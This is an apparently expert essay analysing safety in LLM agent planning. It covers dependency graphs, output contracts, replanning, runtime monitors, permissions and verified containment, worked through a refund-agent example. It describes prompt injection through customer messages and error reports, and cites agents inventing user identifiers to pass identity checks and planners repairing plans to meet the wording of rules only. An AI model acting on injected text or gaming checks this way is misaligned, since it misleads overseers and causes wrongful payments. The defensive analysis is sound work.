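| Join accepts one when all are necessary | a large refund needs two approvals but goes out after one | before the run if somebody wrote a rule about it, otherwise never |
| Steps too fine | separate steps find, open and read a file | never |
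| Steps too coarse | one step pays and notifies the customer | during the run if part of it fails, though the error may not show which part |
| Omitted step | the plan contains no approval | before the run if a rule requires the step, otherwise never |
| Wrong goal | the customer wants a replacement and the plan pays a refund | before the run if a rule captures the request, otherwise never |

Some of the mistakes that software never catches do little harm. If the order lookup waits for the identity check, each refund takes a second longer. A step that does too much can cause more harm. If one step both makes the payment and sends the message, and the message fails, a retry also repeats the payment.

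A join that waits for two patches when one is enough mostly wastes time on retries. The opposite mistake, which Wei doesn't discuss, is more dangerous. Suppose refunds above $500 need approval from both the manager and the finance team, but the planner writes an `any_of` join. The payment can then start as soon as the manager approves, and the runtime marks the finance team's step as skipped. Skipped is a normal final state, so the log contains no failure.

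### Whether output contracts catch a missing dependency

Wei claims that output contracts catch missing dependencies during the run. In the example, the agent must read the login file before analyzing a login bug, but the plan omits this dependency. The analysis then starts with incomplete input, fails its output contract and triggers recovery, so the system "does not silently proceed with corrupt data".

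An output contract checks what a step produces, but not what information the step received. Suppose the contract requires the analysis to name a file, a line and a cause. A model that has seen only the helper file can still name all three, so its analysis passes even if it is wrong. The mistake would probably come to light two steps later, when both of the agent's patches fail the project's tests.

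A better way to catch this kind of mistake is to make each step name the results it uses. If the analysis needs a value called `login_file` and no step has produced it yet, the software can delay the analysis or report an error. It can also draw the arrow itself, because a step that uses another step's result must run after that step.

This doesn't work when a step has to wait for another but uses nothing from it. Suppose a planner draws the refund graph correctly except for one arrow. The payment waits for the identity check and for the refund computation, which supplies the amount, but it doesn't wait for the manager. A run might look like this:

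| Time | Event | What the contract requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:01 | the identity check and the order lookup finish | a verified customer, and an order with a price | pass |
| 10:00:06 | the model computes a refund of $45 | an amount no higher than the price | pass |
| 10:00:06 | the request goes to the manager, and the payment starts | | |
| 10:00:08 | the payment finishes | a receipt for the computed amount | pass |
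| 10:00:12 | the customer gets a message | a confirmation of delivery | pass |
| 11:40:00 | the manager says no | an answer of yes or no | pass |

The payment had a verified customer and a valid amount, so its input was complete. Every contract passed and every step finished, even though the shop paid a refund that the manager later turned down. The log shows that the payment came an hour and forty minutes before the manager's answer, but only a reader who already knows the rule would recognize this as an error.

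This graph also passes the checks before the run. It has no cycle, and the approval counts as a final step because no arrow leaves it. The rule against speculative side effects doesn't block the payment, because nothing in the graph connects the payment to the undecided approval.

The pause for a person's consent before serious side effects might help, but the planner sets the side-effect level, and a planner that omits the arrow may also set the level too low. The shop could prevent this by attaching the level to the payment tool, where the planner can't change it.

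Another remedy is to make the payment tool require proof of approval. The manager's "yes" could create an approval number for one customer and one amount, and the tool could refuse any request without a valid number. If the planner leaves out the arrow, the payment fails at 10:00:06 because it has no approval number. An agent loop can use the same kind of gate, which works however bad the plan is.

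### A missing arrow becomes a race

The complete refund plan permits four orders of the six steps. Without the arrow from the approval to the payment, it permits ten, and in six of those the payment comes before the approval. A scheduler that runs one step at a time might happen to use one of the four safe orders. A parallel scheduler starts the approval and the payment together as soon as the amount is known. Programmers call this a race, because the order in which the steps finish depends on their speed, and a payment service is nearly always faster than a manager.

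An agent loop may avoid the problem, though nothing guarantees it. If the model requests the manager's approval first and waits for the answer, it receives any refusal before it chooses its next step, and it will probably not pay. A scheduler will still pay after a refusal, even if it runs the approval step first, because the graph doesn't connect the payment to the approval.

Wei acknowledges that parallel scheduling spreads a planner's errors. A model working in a loop may correct a mistake at the next step, but if a graph is missing a dependency, several steps can start on a false basis. Wei says this wastes time and tokens. When the steps have side effects, it can also lose money or data.

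Races are also easy to miss in testing. A developer who tests the refund plan will probably replace the manager with a function that immediately returns "yes", so the approval finishes before the payment and the test passes. A test in which the manager says no would expose the mistake, because the payment would go out anyway.

### Missing and misread rules

Software can detect an omission from a plan before the run only if somebody has written a rule that covers it. For example, CaMeLoT could reject a plan that had no approval request because one of its seven rules required such a request.

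If every join in the graph waits for all its predecessors, software can check that the approval always finishes before the payment starts by looking for a chain of arrows from one to the other. Without such a chain, some run can pay first. The check takes a computer almost no time, but somebody has to know that these two steps need a chain between them. A shop that thinks of this rule could also put it in the planner's instructions or in the payment tool, so the dangerous rules are the ones nobody thought of.

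A model can derive some rules from the user's request. Nikolaou and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 read the 97 requests in AgentDojo and list the actions that each one required, counting only actions that change something, such as sending a message. The list was exactly right for 85 requests. In three more, the model correctly treated an action as conditional, which the answer key's format didn't allow for. The model did worst on the banking requests, where it got 12 of 16 right.

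The model filled in one of ten templates for each rule, such as "*b* is allowed only after *a*", and ordinary code translated the result into a temporal logic formula. All 182 formulas were valid and referred only to real tools and facts. When the same model wrote formulas directly, 493 of 494 were valid, but only 182 of 655 were valid when the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano wrote them. The templates therefore prevent malformed rules, but a well-formed rule can still misstate what the user wants. The 12 requests with inexact lists also produced valid formulas.

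If a misread rule is too strict, the checker rejects a good plan. If it leaves out something the user asked for, the checker may accept a plan with the same omission. Security rules don't help with this, because a plan can obey all of them without doing the user's task.

Rules derived from the request also can't cover anything the request leaves out. A customer who writes "please refund my order" doesn't mention that a manager must approve the refund. The shop has to supply that rule, and it has to apply even if the customer asks the agent to skip the approval.

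### What a passed contract is worth

Wei gives a formula for how far people can trust a run in which every contract passed. Let *pᵥ* be the probability that the check on step *v* correctly identifies a passing output, so that 1 − *pᵥ* is the probability of a false positive. If the checks make errors independently of each other, then

Pr(all outputs correct) ≥ ∏ *pᵥ*.

For ten steps with *pᵥ* = 0.95, the product is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Even if every contract passes, the formula guarantees only about a 60% chance that all ten outputs are correct.

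The term "false positive" normally refers to the share of wrong outputs that a check accepts, which a developer can measure by giving the check some wrong outputs. But the formula requires the share of *accepted* outputs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the step produces a correct output.

Suppose a check accepts every correct output and 10% of the wrong ones. A step that is right 80% of the time produces 800 correct outputs and 200 wrong ones in 1,000 attempts. The check accepts all 800 and 20 of the 200, so an accepted output is correct in 800 of 820 cases, or 97.6%. For a step that is right half the time, it is 500 of 550, or 90.9%. In general, if the step is right with probability *r* and the check accepts a wrong output with probability *f*, an accepted output is correct with probability

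*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

| How often the step is right | An accepted output is correct | Ten accepted outputs are all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97.6% | 78% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 39% |
| 20% | 71.4% | 3% |

A developer who measured this check would set *pᵥ* to 0.9, and the formula would give a lower bound of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The first two rows are above that figure, but the third is far below it. With this check, the bound fails when a step is right less than about 47% of the time, so the same contract gives much less assurance for hard steps than for easy ones. The theorem holds if *pᵥ* is defined as the probability that an accepted output is correct, but a developer can't learn that number by testing the check alone.

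Retries raise the chance that a weak check accepts a wrong output. If the step that is right 20% of the time gets three attempts, the chance of ending with a correct output rises from 20% to 45%, but the chance of ending with an accepted wrong one rises from 8% to 18%.

### When one model plans, works and checks

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If errors cluster in certain runs, as they did in the chains of tasks that Wan and colleagues tested, more runs may be entirely correct than the formula predicts. Correlated errors are more harmful when they occur between the model that does the work and the model that checks it.

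Suppose the model misreads the returns policy and computes a full refund where the customer deserves half. If the shop asks the same model to check the amount, it may misread the policy in the same way. A check that accepts 10% of wrong outputs in general might accept 60% of the wrong outputs this model tends to produce. For a step that is right 80% of the time, the chance that an accepted output is correct would then fall from 97.6% to 87%, and the chance that ten in a row are correct would fall from 78% to 25%.

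In Graph Harness, the planner also writes the output contracts, so the same missing information can remove both a protection in the plan and the test that might have revealed the problem. A planner with no information about the approval will omit the arrow that makes the payment wait for it, and will also write a contract for the payment that never mentions approval.

Wei suggests three ways to reduce such errors: check important steps with code where possible, have people review critical ones, and rely on later steps to fail when their input is wrong. Code checks and human reviewers help because they don't share the model's misreadings, although tests written by the same model may repeat them. Later steps offer less protection. A test suite will often fail on a bad patch, but a payment service will send $90 even if the correct amount is $45.

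Chen and colleagues warn of a similar problem in research on agents. If the signals used to train an agent and those used to evaluate it share assumptions about what counts as progress, both can be wrong in the same way, and the measured improvement may not be real.

### How well models plan

Models may be worse at planning graphs than at planning sequences. Wei cites WorfBench, a 2025 benchmark on which even GPT-4 had a 15% gap between the two. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

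Oota and colleagues had a model choose one of their four types of planning before each task, and the software enforced the choice. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model's choices led to a lower success rate than using the single best type for every task. The exception was Gemma on WebArena, where the model's choices led to a 43% success rate, compared with 38% for the single best type. However, Oota and colleagues write in their introduction that the models' choices did worse in every combination.

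The best type is known only in hindsight, so a random choice is a fairer comparison. The average of the four types' success rates is the expected result of picking one at random for each task. The models beat that average in seven combinations and fell below it in five, mostly by small margins. DeepSeek's 72% on ALFWorld, for example, was slightly below the about 74% expected from random choices.

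When DeepSeek reasoned before choosing a type, its success rate fell from 72% to 66% on ALFWorld and from 46% to 38% on WebArena. Showing it examples of tasks with suitable types raised its ALFWorld rate from 72% to 79%. A developer could also avoid the choice by using the best single type for every task and allowing three attempts. On three of the four benchmarks, this came within 3 percentage points of a perfect choice for every task.

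A model also could not reliably tell good plans from bad ones by reading them. Gemma graded DeepSeek's and Qwen's ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3. DeepSeek's sequential plans got a higher average grade than its search plans (2.84 versus 2.53) but solved fewer of the tasks (64% versus 91%). Across individual tasks, the correlation between grade and success was never stronger than 0.18, so the grades accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success.

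This is a bad sign for having one model review and approve another's plan. Part of the reason may be that most plans received similar grades, so there was little variation to correlate with anything. Success also depended on how the software ran the plan, and each search had several attempts.

In the same experiments, models often wrote more steps than they needed. DeepSeek's hierarchical plans on ALFWorld averaged 13 steps. The agent completed the whole plan in only 37% of tasks but succeeded in 84%, so in nearly half of all tasks it reached the goal with some steps undone.

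#### Comparing plans with human ones

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compares plans written by GPT-5 nano with human plans for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the home store. Experts had already marked the essential stages of each task, and the researchers turned these into the human plans, of about three steps each. GPT-5 nano wrote its plans either in plain English or in PDDL, a formal language that specifies each step's preconditions and effects.

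| Comparison with the human plan | English | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps that the model matched | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps that it matched only in part | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Human steps that it split into several | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps that it omitted | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Model's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The model usually erred by writing too much. Its omission rate was 4.2%, or roughly one omitted step for every eight plans, since plans had about three steps each. The formal language halved this rate, possibly because a planner that has to state what each step requires is more likely to include the step that provides it.

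A plan can differ from the human one without being worse. When the model split a human step that the agent couldn't carry out, the agent could carry out the smaller steps in about 70% of cases. But splitting a step that was already compact could do harm, so no single step size is always right.

Better plans also wouldn't have prevented most of these agents' failures. Even with the human plans, the agent completed every step in only 38.5% of tasks and achieved the user's goal in 36.4%. It repeated failed actions, opened links that didn't exist, and took many actions that changed nothing on the page.

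GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, wrote the plans, carried them out, and judged both whether each step had worked and the final result. The researchers checked a sample of its judgments by hand. Current models would surely be better at both planning and clicking, but one may have improved more than the other.

### What developers test

Developers seem to test planning less than other parts of an agent. In a study of 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 agent applications, tools and workflows, which are ordinary code, received over 70% of the testing effort, while the part where a model plans received less than 5%.

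The difference is understandable, since a conventional test compares a result with one expected answer, and a model may write several good plans for the same task. Some developers may also evaluate whole runs, which a count of tests in the code would miss. Fixed control flow is easier to test because a plan that a developer wrote, or a template that every request uses, is ordinary code that ordinary tests can cover.

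But that advantage exists only if developers write the tests. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used agent systems, including OpenClaw and OpenHands. On average, the existing tests ran only 44% of the lines in code whose behavior depends on a model's output, such as code that reads a tool call and decides what to run. This was close to the 49% for the systems as a whole.

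The researchers also planted small faults in the code to see whether the tests would catch them. On average the tests caught 34%, from 4% in RD-Agent to 71% in Kimi Code. Tool permission checks were generally better tested than the code that coordinates agents, where the possible situations are harder to list. With a test generator built for such code, Xiong and colleagues found 122 bugs in the latest versions of these systems, 88 of them previously unknown. So an agent can have a correct plan and still do the wrong thing because of a fault in the software that runs it.

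### A wrong plan that people can read

Wei accepts that Graph Harness can't guarantee a correct plan, but argues that a planning mistake at least produces "a wrong plan version, not a silently corrupted context". People can read the wrong plan, run it again and correct it. They can also replace the planner without changing the rest of the system.

In the refund case, an engineer can look up the plan version for that payment after the manager complains, see that no arrow leads from the approval to the payment, and reproduce the mistake with a test customer. If every refund uses the same template, adding the missing arrow fixes all later refunds. In an agent loop, the engineer could read the transcript but might run the same request fifty times without seeing the early payment again.

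A mistake in a shared template also recurs on every request, so it may do far more damage than a loop that occasionally skips the approval. But it is much easier to find because it appears on the first day, while the loop's rare mistake could stay hidden for months.

The software reported success, so someone still has to notice the error, either directly or through a separate record such as a monthly comparison of payments with approvals. By the time the error is corrected, the first payments have already gone out. This may be acceptable for a $45 refund, but not when an agent has deleted a company's only copy of its data.

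The reply is weaker when a model draws a new plan for every request, because correcting one graph doesn't correct the next, which may lack the same arrow or a different one. The engineer then has to add a rule that the checker applies to every later plan, or put a gate on the payment tool. The engineer can add such a rule for each mistake that people find.

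## Does replanning give control back to the model?

A new rule protects later plans, but an agent may discover halfway through a run that its current plan can't work. Suppose the refund agent tries to pay, and the payment service replies that the customer's card account has been closed. The plan contains no other way to pay, so the customer gets nothing unless the plan can change. If a model can write a new plan, it may add a bank transfer but leave out the manager's approval. The model may have read the customer's messages by then, and one of them could claim that the manager has already approved $500.

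A fixed plan fails when conditions differ from what the planner assumed. If the model can then revise the plan, it chooses the control flow again, this time influenced by whatever it has read.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide to agents that plan first and then act, argues that such agents resist prompt injection because their control flow is "locked in" before they read untrusted data. It also calls a fixed plan brittle, since a service may return something unexpected or an early result may undermine the later steps. It therefore recommends a model that can replan after every step. That model reads the results of earlier steps, so the control flow is no longer locked in.

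How much control returns to the model depends on what the planner sees when it plans again and on what it can't change.

| Design | When the plan can change | What the planner sees | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches written in advance | never; the run only selects a branch | the request | every step and branch |
| Replanner after each step | after any step | the goal, the plan, and all steps so far with their results | only limits outside the plan |
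| New plan versions (Graph Harness) | after a retry and a patch have failed | failures and earlier plans | the steps and arrows, until the next version |
| Repair before execution (CaMeLoT) | only before the run | the broken rule and a path that breaks it | the rules, and the plan once it starts |

### Branches written in advance

A planner can prepare for problems that it foresees. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan that switches to a second tool if the first one fails. The refund plan could offer store credit in the same way:

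```
result = pay(customer, refund)
if result == "account closed":
    issue_credit(customer, refund)
```

Both lines come after the manager's approval, so the approval rule holds whichever way the shop pays. Software can check both paths before the run, and switching between them needs no further model call. False data can still send the program down the wrong branch, as the fake cookie notice did with agents that operate a computer, but an attacker can't add a branch.

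A branch helps only if somebody foresaw the problem. Preparing for many problems also makes plans long, as it did for those agents. Del Rosario and colleagues would keep full replanning for cases no branch covers.

### A replanner after each step

Replanning gives control back to the model with the replanner that Del Rosario and colleagues recommend, except where software outside the plan sets limits. The replanner can continue with the plan, write a new one, or declare the task complete, which is close to an agent loop. The written plan may help the model keep to the task, but the model can replace it. If the model believes the message about the $500, it can drop the approval step, as it could in an agent loop.

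Replanning can weaken those limits too. In the guide's sample agent, the planner names one tool for each step, and the software gives the step only that tool. A step that adds up costs therefore can't send an email. But a replanner influenced by an attacker can add a step and name the email tool for it. A role with a fixed list of permitted tools would set a firmer limit, but the guide suggests that the planner assign the roles, so that limit holds only if the replanner can't assign a more powerful role.

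For the riskiest tasks, the guide recommends that an expert approve the plan before anything runs. With a replanner, the expert would have to approve every new plan too. The guide also cites research in which plausible but wrong plans misled people, who were better at judging a specific action. For the refund shop, approving each payment is probably a better safeguard than approving each plan.

Frequent replanning also costs more. Planning first saves money partly because the expensive planner runs only once or twice. According to the guide, a planning call for a complex task can use up to 4,500 tokens, so writing a new plan after each of ten steps could use 45,000 tokens on planning alone.

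A developer could reduce the risk by restricting what the replanner reads. As in CaMeL, a separate model without tools could read the outside data. It would then send the replanner one of eight fixed codes, such as "account closed" or "amount too high". An attacker might cause the wrong code to be sent, but couldn't put an instruction in it. A planner that receives only one of eight codes could have written a branch for each beforehand, so replanning mainly saves the work of writing the seven branches that wouldn't be used. It also has the same weakness as the branches, because an event that nobody listed is reported only as "other".

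### New plan versions and old side effects

Graph Harness replans less often because it must first attempt a retry and a patch. Until it replans, the model can't change the steps or the arrows between them. When it does replan, the planner replaces the whole plan. The software checks the new plan's form, but a plan that leaves out the manager's approval can pass that check.

The separation of contexts in Graph Harness doesn't protect the planner either. It keeps the history of failures away from the running steps, whereas CaMeL keeps outside data away from the planner. If a web page causes a step to fail and the error report quotes the page, the Graph Harness planner may read that text just before it writes the next version of the plan.

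The recovery ladder delays each new plan but doesn't limit the number of plans, although Wei says it prevents unbounded replanning. A developer can add a limit. The refund agent may wait a day for the manager in each version of the plan, so a limit of three versions would end the task after a little over three days.

The side effects of the old plan are a harder problem. Suppose version 1 pays the customer $45, but the notification then fails because the plan has no step to fetch their email address. The planner adds that step in version 2. Wei doesn't specify what happens to work that succeeded under version 1, and Wei's list of the history given to the planner mentions failures and earlier plans, but not successes. If version 2 contains a payment step, the scheduler may treat it as new and pay the customer again.

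Some steps of the old plan may also still be running when the new plan starts. The condition for replanning covers only failed steps, and Wei's table of permitted state changes has no way to cancel a running step. A payment from version 1 of the plan could therefore still be in progress when version 2 starts another. Wei leaves rollback to a later design.

A developer can prevent the second payment by recording completed side effects outside the plans and tying the idempotency key to the refund request. The payment service then recognizes a repeated request even if a different version of the plan sends it. If the key included the version number, the shop could pay twice. The manager's approval of a $45 refund also shouldn't carry over if version 2 computes a refund of $60.

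Replacing less of the plan would also help. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest dividing a long plan among several planners, so that only the faulty part needs a new plan. Replanning would then not affect a payment already completed in another part.

Wei doesn't recommend Graph Harness for tasks that need constant replanning. One of Wei's examples is "Investigate the outage and fix whatever is broken", where the repair depends on a diagnosis that nobody has made yet. For these tasks, Wei recommends an agent loop or a graph that can change during the run.

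### Repair before any tool runs

CaMeLoT avoids much of the dilemma by changing the plan before running it. When its model checker rejects a plan, the planner receives the broken rule, a simplified description of the path that breaks it, and general instructions for repair. The planner then writes a new plan for the checker to examine, and the process repeats until a plan passes or the repair budget runs out.

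Nikolaou and colleagues describe a plan that disconnects a computer without asking for approval. The planner could repair this plan by adding the request. The model would then be choosing the control flow again, but no tool has run yet, so there are no results for an attacker to tamper with and no side effects to undo. The new plan must also obey the same rules as the old one.

Repairing the plan before the run can't help with the closed card account, because the agent learns that the account is closed only when it tries to pay. CaMeL may still block a call during the run, too. If the planner then received the facts that led to the block and wrote a new plan, the dilemma would return.

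Nobody has yet shown how often these repairs succeed. Nikolaou and colleagues switched repair off in their main comparison, except for a single prompt when a plan contained code that CaMeLoT couldn't handle.

### Replanning on live websites

Aghzal and colleagues measured replanning during a run in the same experiments that compared models' plans with human ones. One task was to find the deals at a particular amusement park. The model's plan required choosing the park from a menu, which the agent tried and failed to do three times. The human plan was to go to the park's own page instead.

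An agent that failed a step several times could replan once. The replanner read the current web page, the actions so far and a description of the failure. It then continued from the last successful step or started over. The table compares GPT-5 nano's English and PDDL plans with the human ones before and after replanning.

| Comparison with the human plan | English, before | English, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
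|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps that the model matched | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human steps that it omitted | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Model's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

The new plans were less like the human ones, yet the agent completed more steps and more tasks with them. Aghzal and colleagues describe the improvement as substantial for GPT-5 nano and minimal for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that after exploring the website, a model writes plans that are easier to carry out.

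The increase in omitted steps may be partly due to how they were counted. A replanner that continued from an earlier step needed to list only the remaining steps, so a comparison with the full human plan could count finished steps as missing. Replanning also gave the agent more attempts, which may explain some of the higher success rate. Some replanning may have been unnecessary, because a model judged whether each step had worked, and the researchers agreed with only 41 of the 50 judgments they checked.

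If the replanner did better because it had seen the website, an attacker could exploit that same access. The experiment included no attacks, so it didn't measure how often a malicious page would have taken over the new plan. CaMeL plans without information from the website, which helps explain why it lowered success on ordinary tasks.

### What happens after software blocks an action

Ideally, software that detects a violation during a run would produce new steps that obey the rules and still complete the task. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found no system that did this. The enforcement systems they cover block an action, log it, redirect it or abort the task. The system by Kamath and colleagues comes closest, but it replaces only one forbidden tool call at a time.

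The survey's literature search ended in May 2026, before CaMeLoT appeared, which can replace a whole plan but only before the run starts. A repeat search in September found ten earlier studies that the first had missed and that looked eligible. In one system the survey covers, a model criticizes and revises a plan, and 96.5% of the sequences settled within three rounds. But no formal check establishes that the final plan obeys the rules.

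Blocking alone can leave most tasks unfinished. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer service agents in which software blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past the identity check, and others found a different unsafe route. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from a single study. In the price negotiations described earlier, help with replanning after a block prevented most of this kind of loss.

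### Plans that pass the check and miss its purpose

A plan that is repaired until it passes its checks could still fail to do what the checks are meant to ensure. For example, an invented identifier can pass an identity check without identifying anyone. Nikolaou and colleagues report no such case, so what follows is an inference from their published rules.

The planner could revise the rejected plan for messaging Bob by replacing the address lookup with a guessed address. The checker treats fixed text as trusted, so the new plan would pass, and the message might go to a stranger.

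Another rule forbids disconnecting a computer immediately after scanning attachments, presumably so that the agent considers the results first. The planner could satisfy it by inserting any step between the two, such as a lookup whose result it ignores.

The planner could also remove the forbidden action and abandon the user's task. Rules derived from the user's request offer some protection against this. In 20 test cases, they rejected every bad plan and accepted every good one. But the researchers wrote those plans by hand, so the test did not include a planner revising its plans in response to the checker.

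Repair can increase both the number of good plans and the number of bad plans that pass the checker. In an invented example, 50 of a planner's 100 first plans are good, 5 are bad but pass, and the checker rejects the other 45. The planner then repairs those 45 until they all pass, but 15 of them satisfy only the wording of the rules and are still bad. There are now 80 good plans instead of 50, and 20 bad plans that pass instead of 5. The share of accepted plans that are bad has risen from 9% to 20%.

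A developer could keep some rules out of the feedback and use them only to test the repaired plan. A plan that fails one of these rules should go to a person, because sending the failure back to the planner would reveal the rule, and the planner could then satisfy it in wording alone.

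## What can go wrong inside a step when the order is fixed?

Rules about order limit when a step may start, but not what it does once it starts. Qi and colleagues leave the model "free to use any tool" at every node of the program. The model can't change which function runs next, but if its tools are broad enough, it can do a later function's work early.

In the refund agent, the order lookup is a single fixed query. Suppose customers often mistype their order numbers, so the developer replaces the query with a model that can search the database freely. The same database has a table of approved refunds, and the payment service pays every refund listed there. If the model's login can write to that table, and a customer's message tells the model to add a $500 refund, the money may go out before the manager has seen the request. The scheduler still runs the remaining steps in the right order,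 and its log looks normal.

The argument from enforced order assumed that the payment couldn't happen by any other route. A reader can't confirm this from the plan, because it depends on what each step can access.

### How much to put in one step

The rest of the program treats the capped agent loop that Qi and colleagues suggest for open-ended work as a single step, and checks only its result. Suppose the loop allows up to five calls, each to any of six tools. Even ignoring the arguments, the model can make 6 + 6² + 6³ + 6⁴ + 6⁵ = 9,330 different sequences of calls.

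At the other extreme, each step is one tool call with its arguments already specified. The plan then covers everything the agent does, but the planner has to foresee every call. This is why the fixed plans for operating a computer were so long.

*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that compromise. In HIPLAN, a planner sets milestones and an executor works out the steps between them. ADaPT attempts the whole task first and divides it only if that attempt fails. This reduces planning, but failure is an unreliable sign of danger, since the order lookup that added a refund would have counted as a success.

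For safety, it makes more sense to divide the work where serious side effects occur. The payment gets its own step. A long investigation can remain one large step if its tools only read data, because all 9,330 sequences then leave the shop's records unchanged.

### Permissions for each step

Security engineers call this least privilege: each part of a system gets only the access it needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which it can apply to an agent. For the order lookup, they might look like this:

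| Level | Limit for the order lookup |
|---|---|
| Visible tools | the order search and nothing else |
| Calls | a search only when the current step requires one |
| Arguments | only orders that belong to this customer |
| Returned data | the price and date, but no card details |
| Delegation | a subagent gets no more access than its part requires |

Models don't reliably limit themselves this way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes telling models to choose weaker tools, or training them to retry a weak tool before using a stronger one. Removing the stronger tool from the step works regardless of which tool the model would choose.

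*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an audit of three agent frameworks. All three could restrict which tools were available to an agent, but none checked each call's arguments by default. In such a framework, a step with access to a payment tool can pay any amount to any customer unless the developer adds a check.

The developer can also limit what passes between steps and what a step can access on the machine. If the order lookup can return only a number, a date and a price instead of free text, it can't pass on an instruction hidden in the database. It can still return a false price, which is why CaMeL also records where each value came from. To limit access to the machine, the developer can run the step in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own limits on files and network access. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that allows each tool call, refuses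 it or asks a person, with a sandbox underneath that limits shell commands and file access.

Permissions arguably matter more than order. A permission can enforce an order even when the plan is wrong, as with the approval number that the payment tool could require. But no ordering of the steps stops a lookup with write access from adding a refund.

*ToolFence* (2026) combines the two in one check. A model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data, and writes a set of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, the allowed arguments, the evidence required for a call, and how many calls the agent may make. Before every call, ordinary code checks it against these limits and the current stage of the workflow. For the refund agent, a permission could allow one payment of the approved amount to this customer, only after the approval.

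Like gates, permissions can't make a necessary step happen. They are also hard to set correctly. If a model derives them from the request, it may grant too few and block legitimate work, or grant too many and leave harmful actions possible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as how many attacks a system prevents.

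### Rules enforced at each call

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent proposes them, the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. One of the systems they compare is Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues built for the customer-service tests described earlier. It keeps a record of every tool call, its result and the relevant facts from the shop's database. A rule for opening an order reads, in simplified form:

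```
before get_order_details(order):
    an earlier identity lookup found a user
    that user owns the order
    the order exists
```

When the model starts to write a tool call, Agent-C translates the rule and the record into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the call would break the rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model generate a different call. With open-weight models, it can reject a partly written call and have the model rewrite a single argument. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C must request a whole new call. Agent-C guarantees that no forbidden call runs, but it stops after a set number of attempts, so the model may not find a useful call.

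Because Agent-C has access to the database, it can enforce rules about more than order. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal. The instructions forbade this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund that way when Agent-C wasn't enforcing them. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

The rule behind that refusal is looser than the policy it came from. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the user's account, but the published formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". A refund to somebody else's gift card would pass unless the refund tool makes its own check.

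Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, use simpler rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check, and a response. A rule for the refund agent could be:

```
rule @unapproved_payment
trigger Pay
check !approved_by_manager
enforce stop
end
```

The other possible responses are to ask the user, run a predefined action, or have a model reconsider. Only the last leaves the outcome to the model's judgment. Somebody also has to write the code behind `approved_by_manager`, and the rule won't work reliably if that code is wrong.

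AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code runs in its tests and every hazardous action in ten categories of household robot tasks, and it added delays of milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1, now well out of date, wrote the rules for the robots, about 96% of the warnings from those rules were correct, but 29% of the hazards went undetected.

Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for perfect compliance as very uncertain because it comes from two studies in narrow domains. They also point out that a monitor can't examine actions the agent hasn't proposed yet. If the shop requires a second approval for refunds above $500, an agent could issue two refunds of $300, and each would pass a rule applied to each call separately. To catch this, the rule has to apply to the total refunded on the order.

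### A proof that holds whatever the model does

A monitor is also software and may have bugs. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of the framework that stands between a model and the outside world. The proof makes no assumption about the model, so it requires the framework to behave correctly for every possible sequence of actions the model could take.

They write the policy as a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*), where *s* is the state before a step, *a* the action the model requests, *e* the effect that leaves the framework, and *s′* the state afterwards. If the framework rejects an action, *e* is simply "no effect". The theorem says that for every sequence of actions *a₀*, *a₁*, *a₂*, …, the condition holds at every step. The proof has three parts:

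1. A simple abstract machine obeys the policy for every sequence of actions.
2. The framework and the abstract machine start in matching states.
3. Whenever the framework takes a step, the abstract machine can take a matching step with the same action. If the policy allows the abstract step, it also allows the real one.

By induction, every run of the framework matches a run of the abstract machine and so obeys the policy. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified each part and compiled the result to Python.

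Moon and Varshney used PocketFlow, a very small framework that runs an agent as a graph of steps, with an interface of four kinds of action. They proved that the agent can read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps.

These guarantees are narrower than they may sound. If the payment tool is on the approved list, the agent can pay any amount at any time. The method could also prove a rule about amounts or approvals, but someone would have to add it. The published file rule requires each path to begin with the name of the workspace folder. A path such as `/work/../private` begins with `/work` but leads out of that folder, so the guarantee also depends on other code resolving such paths before the rule is checked.

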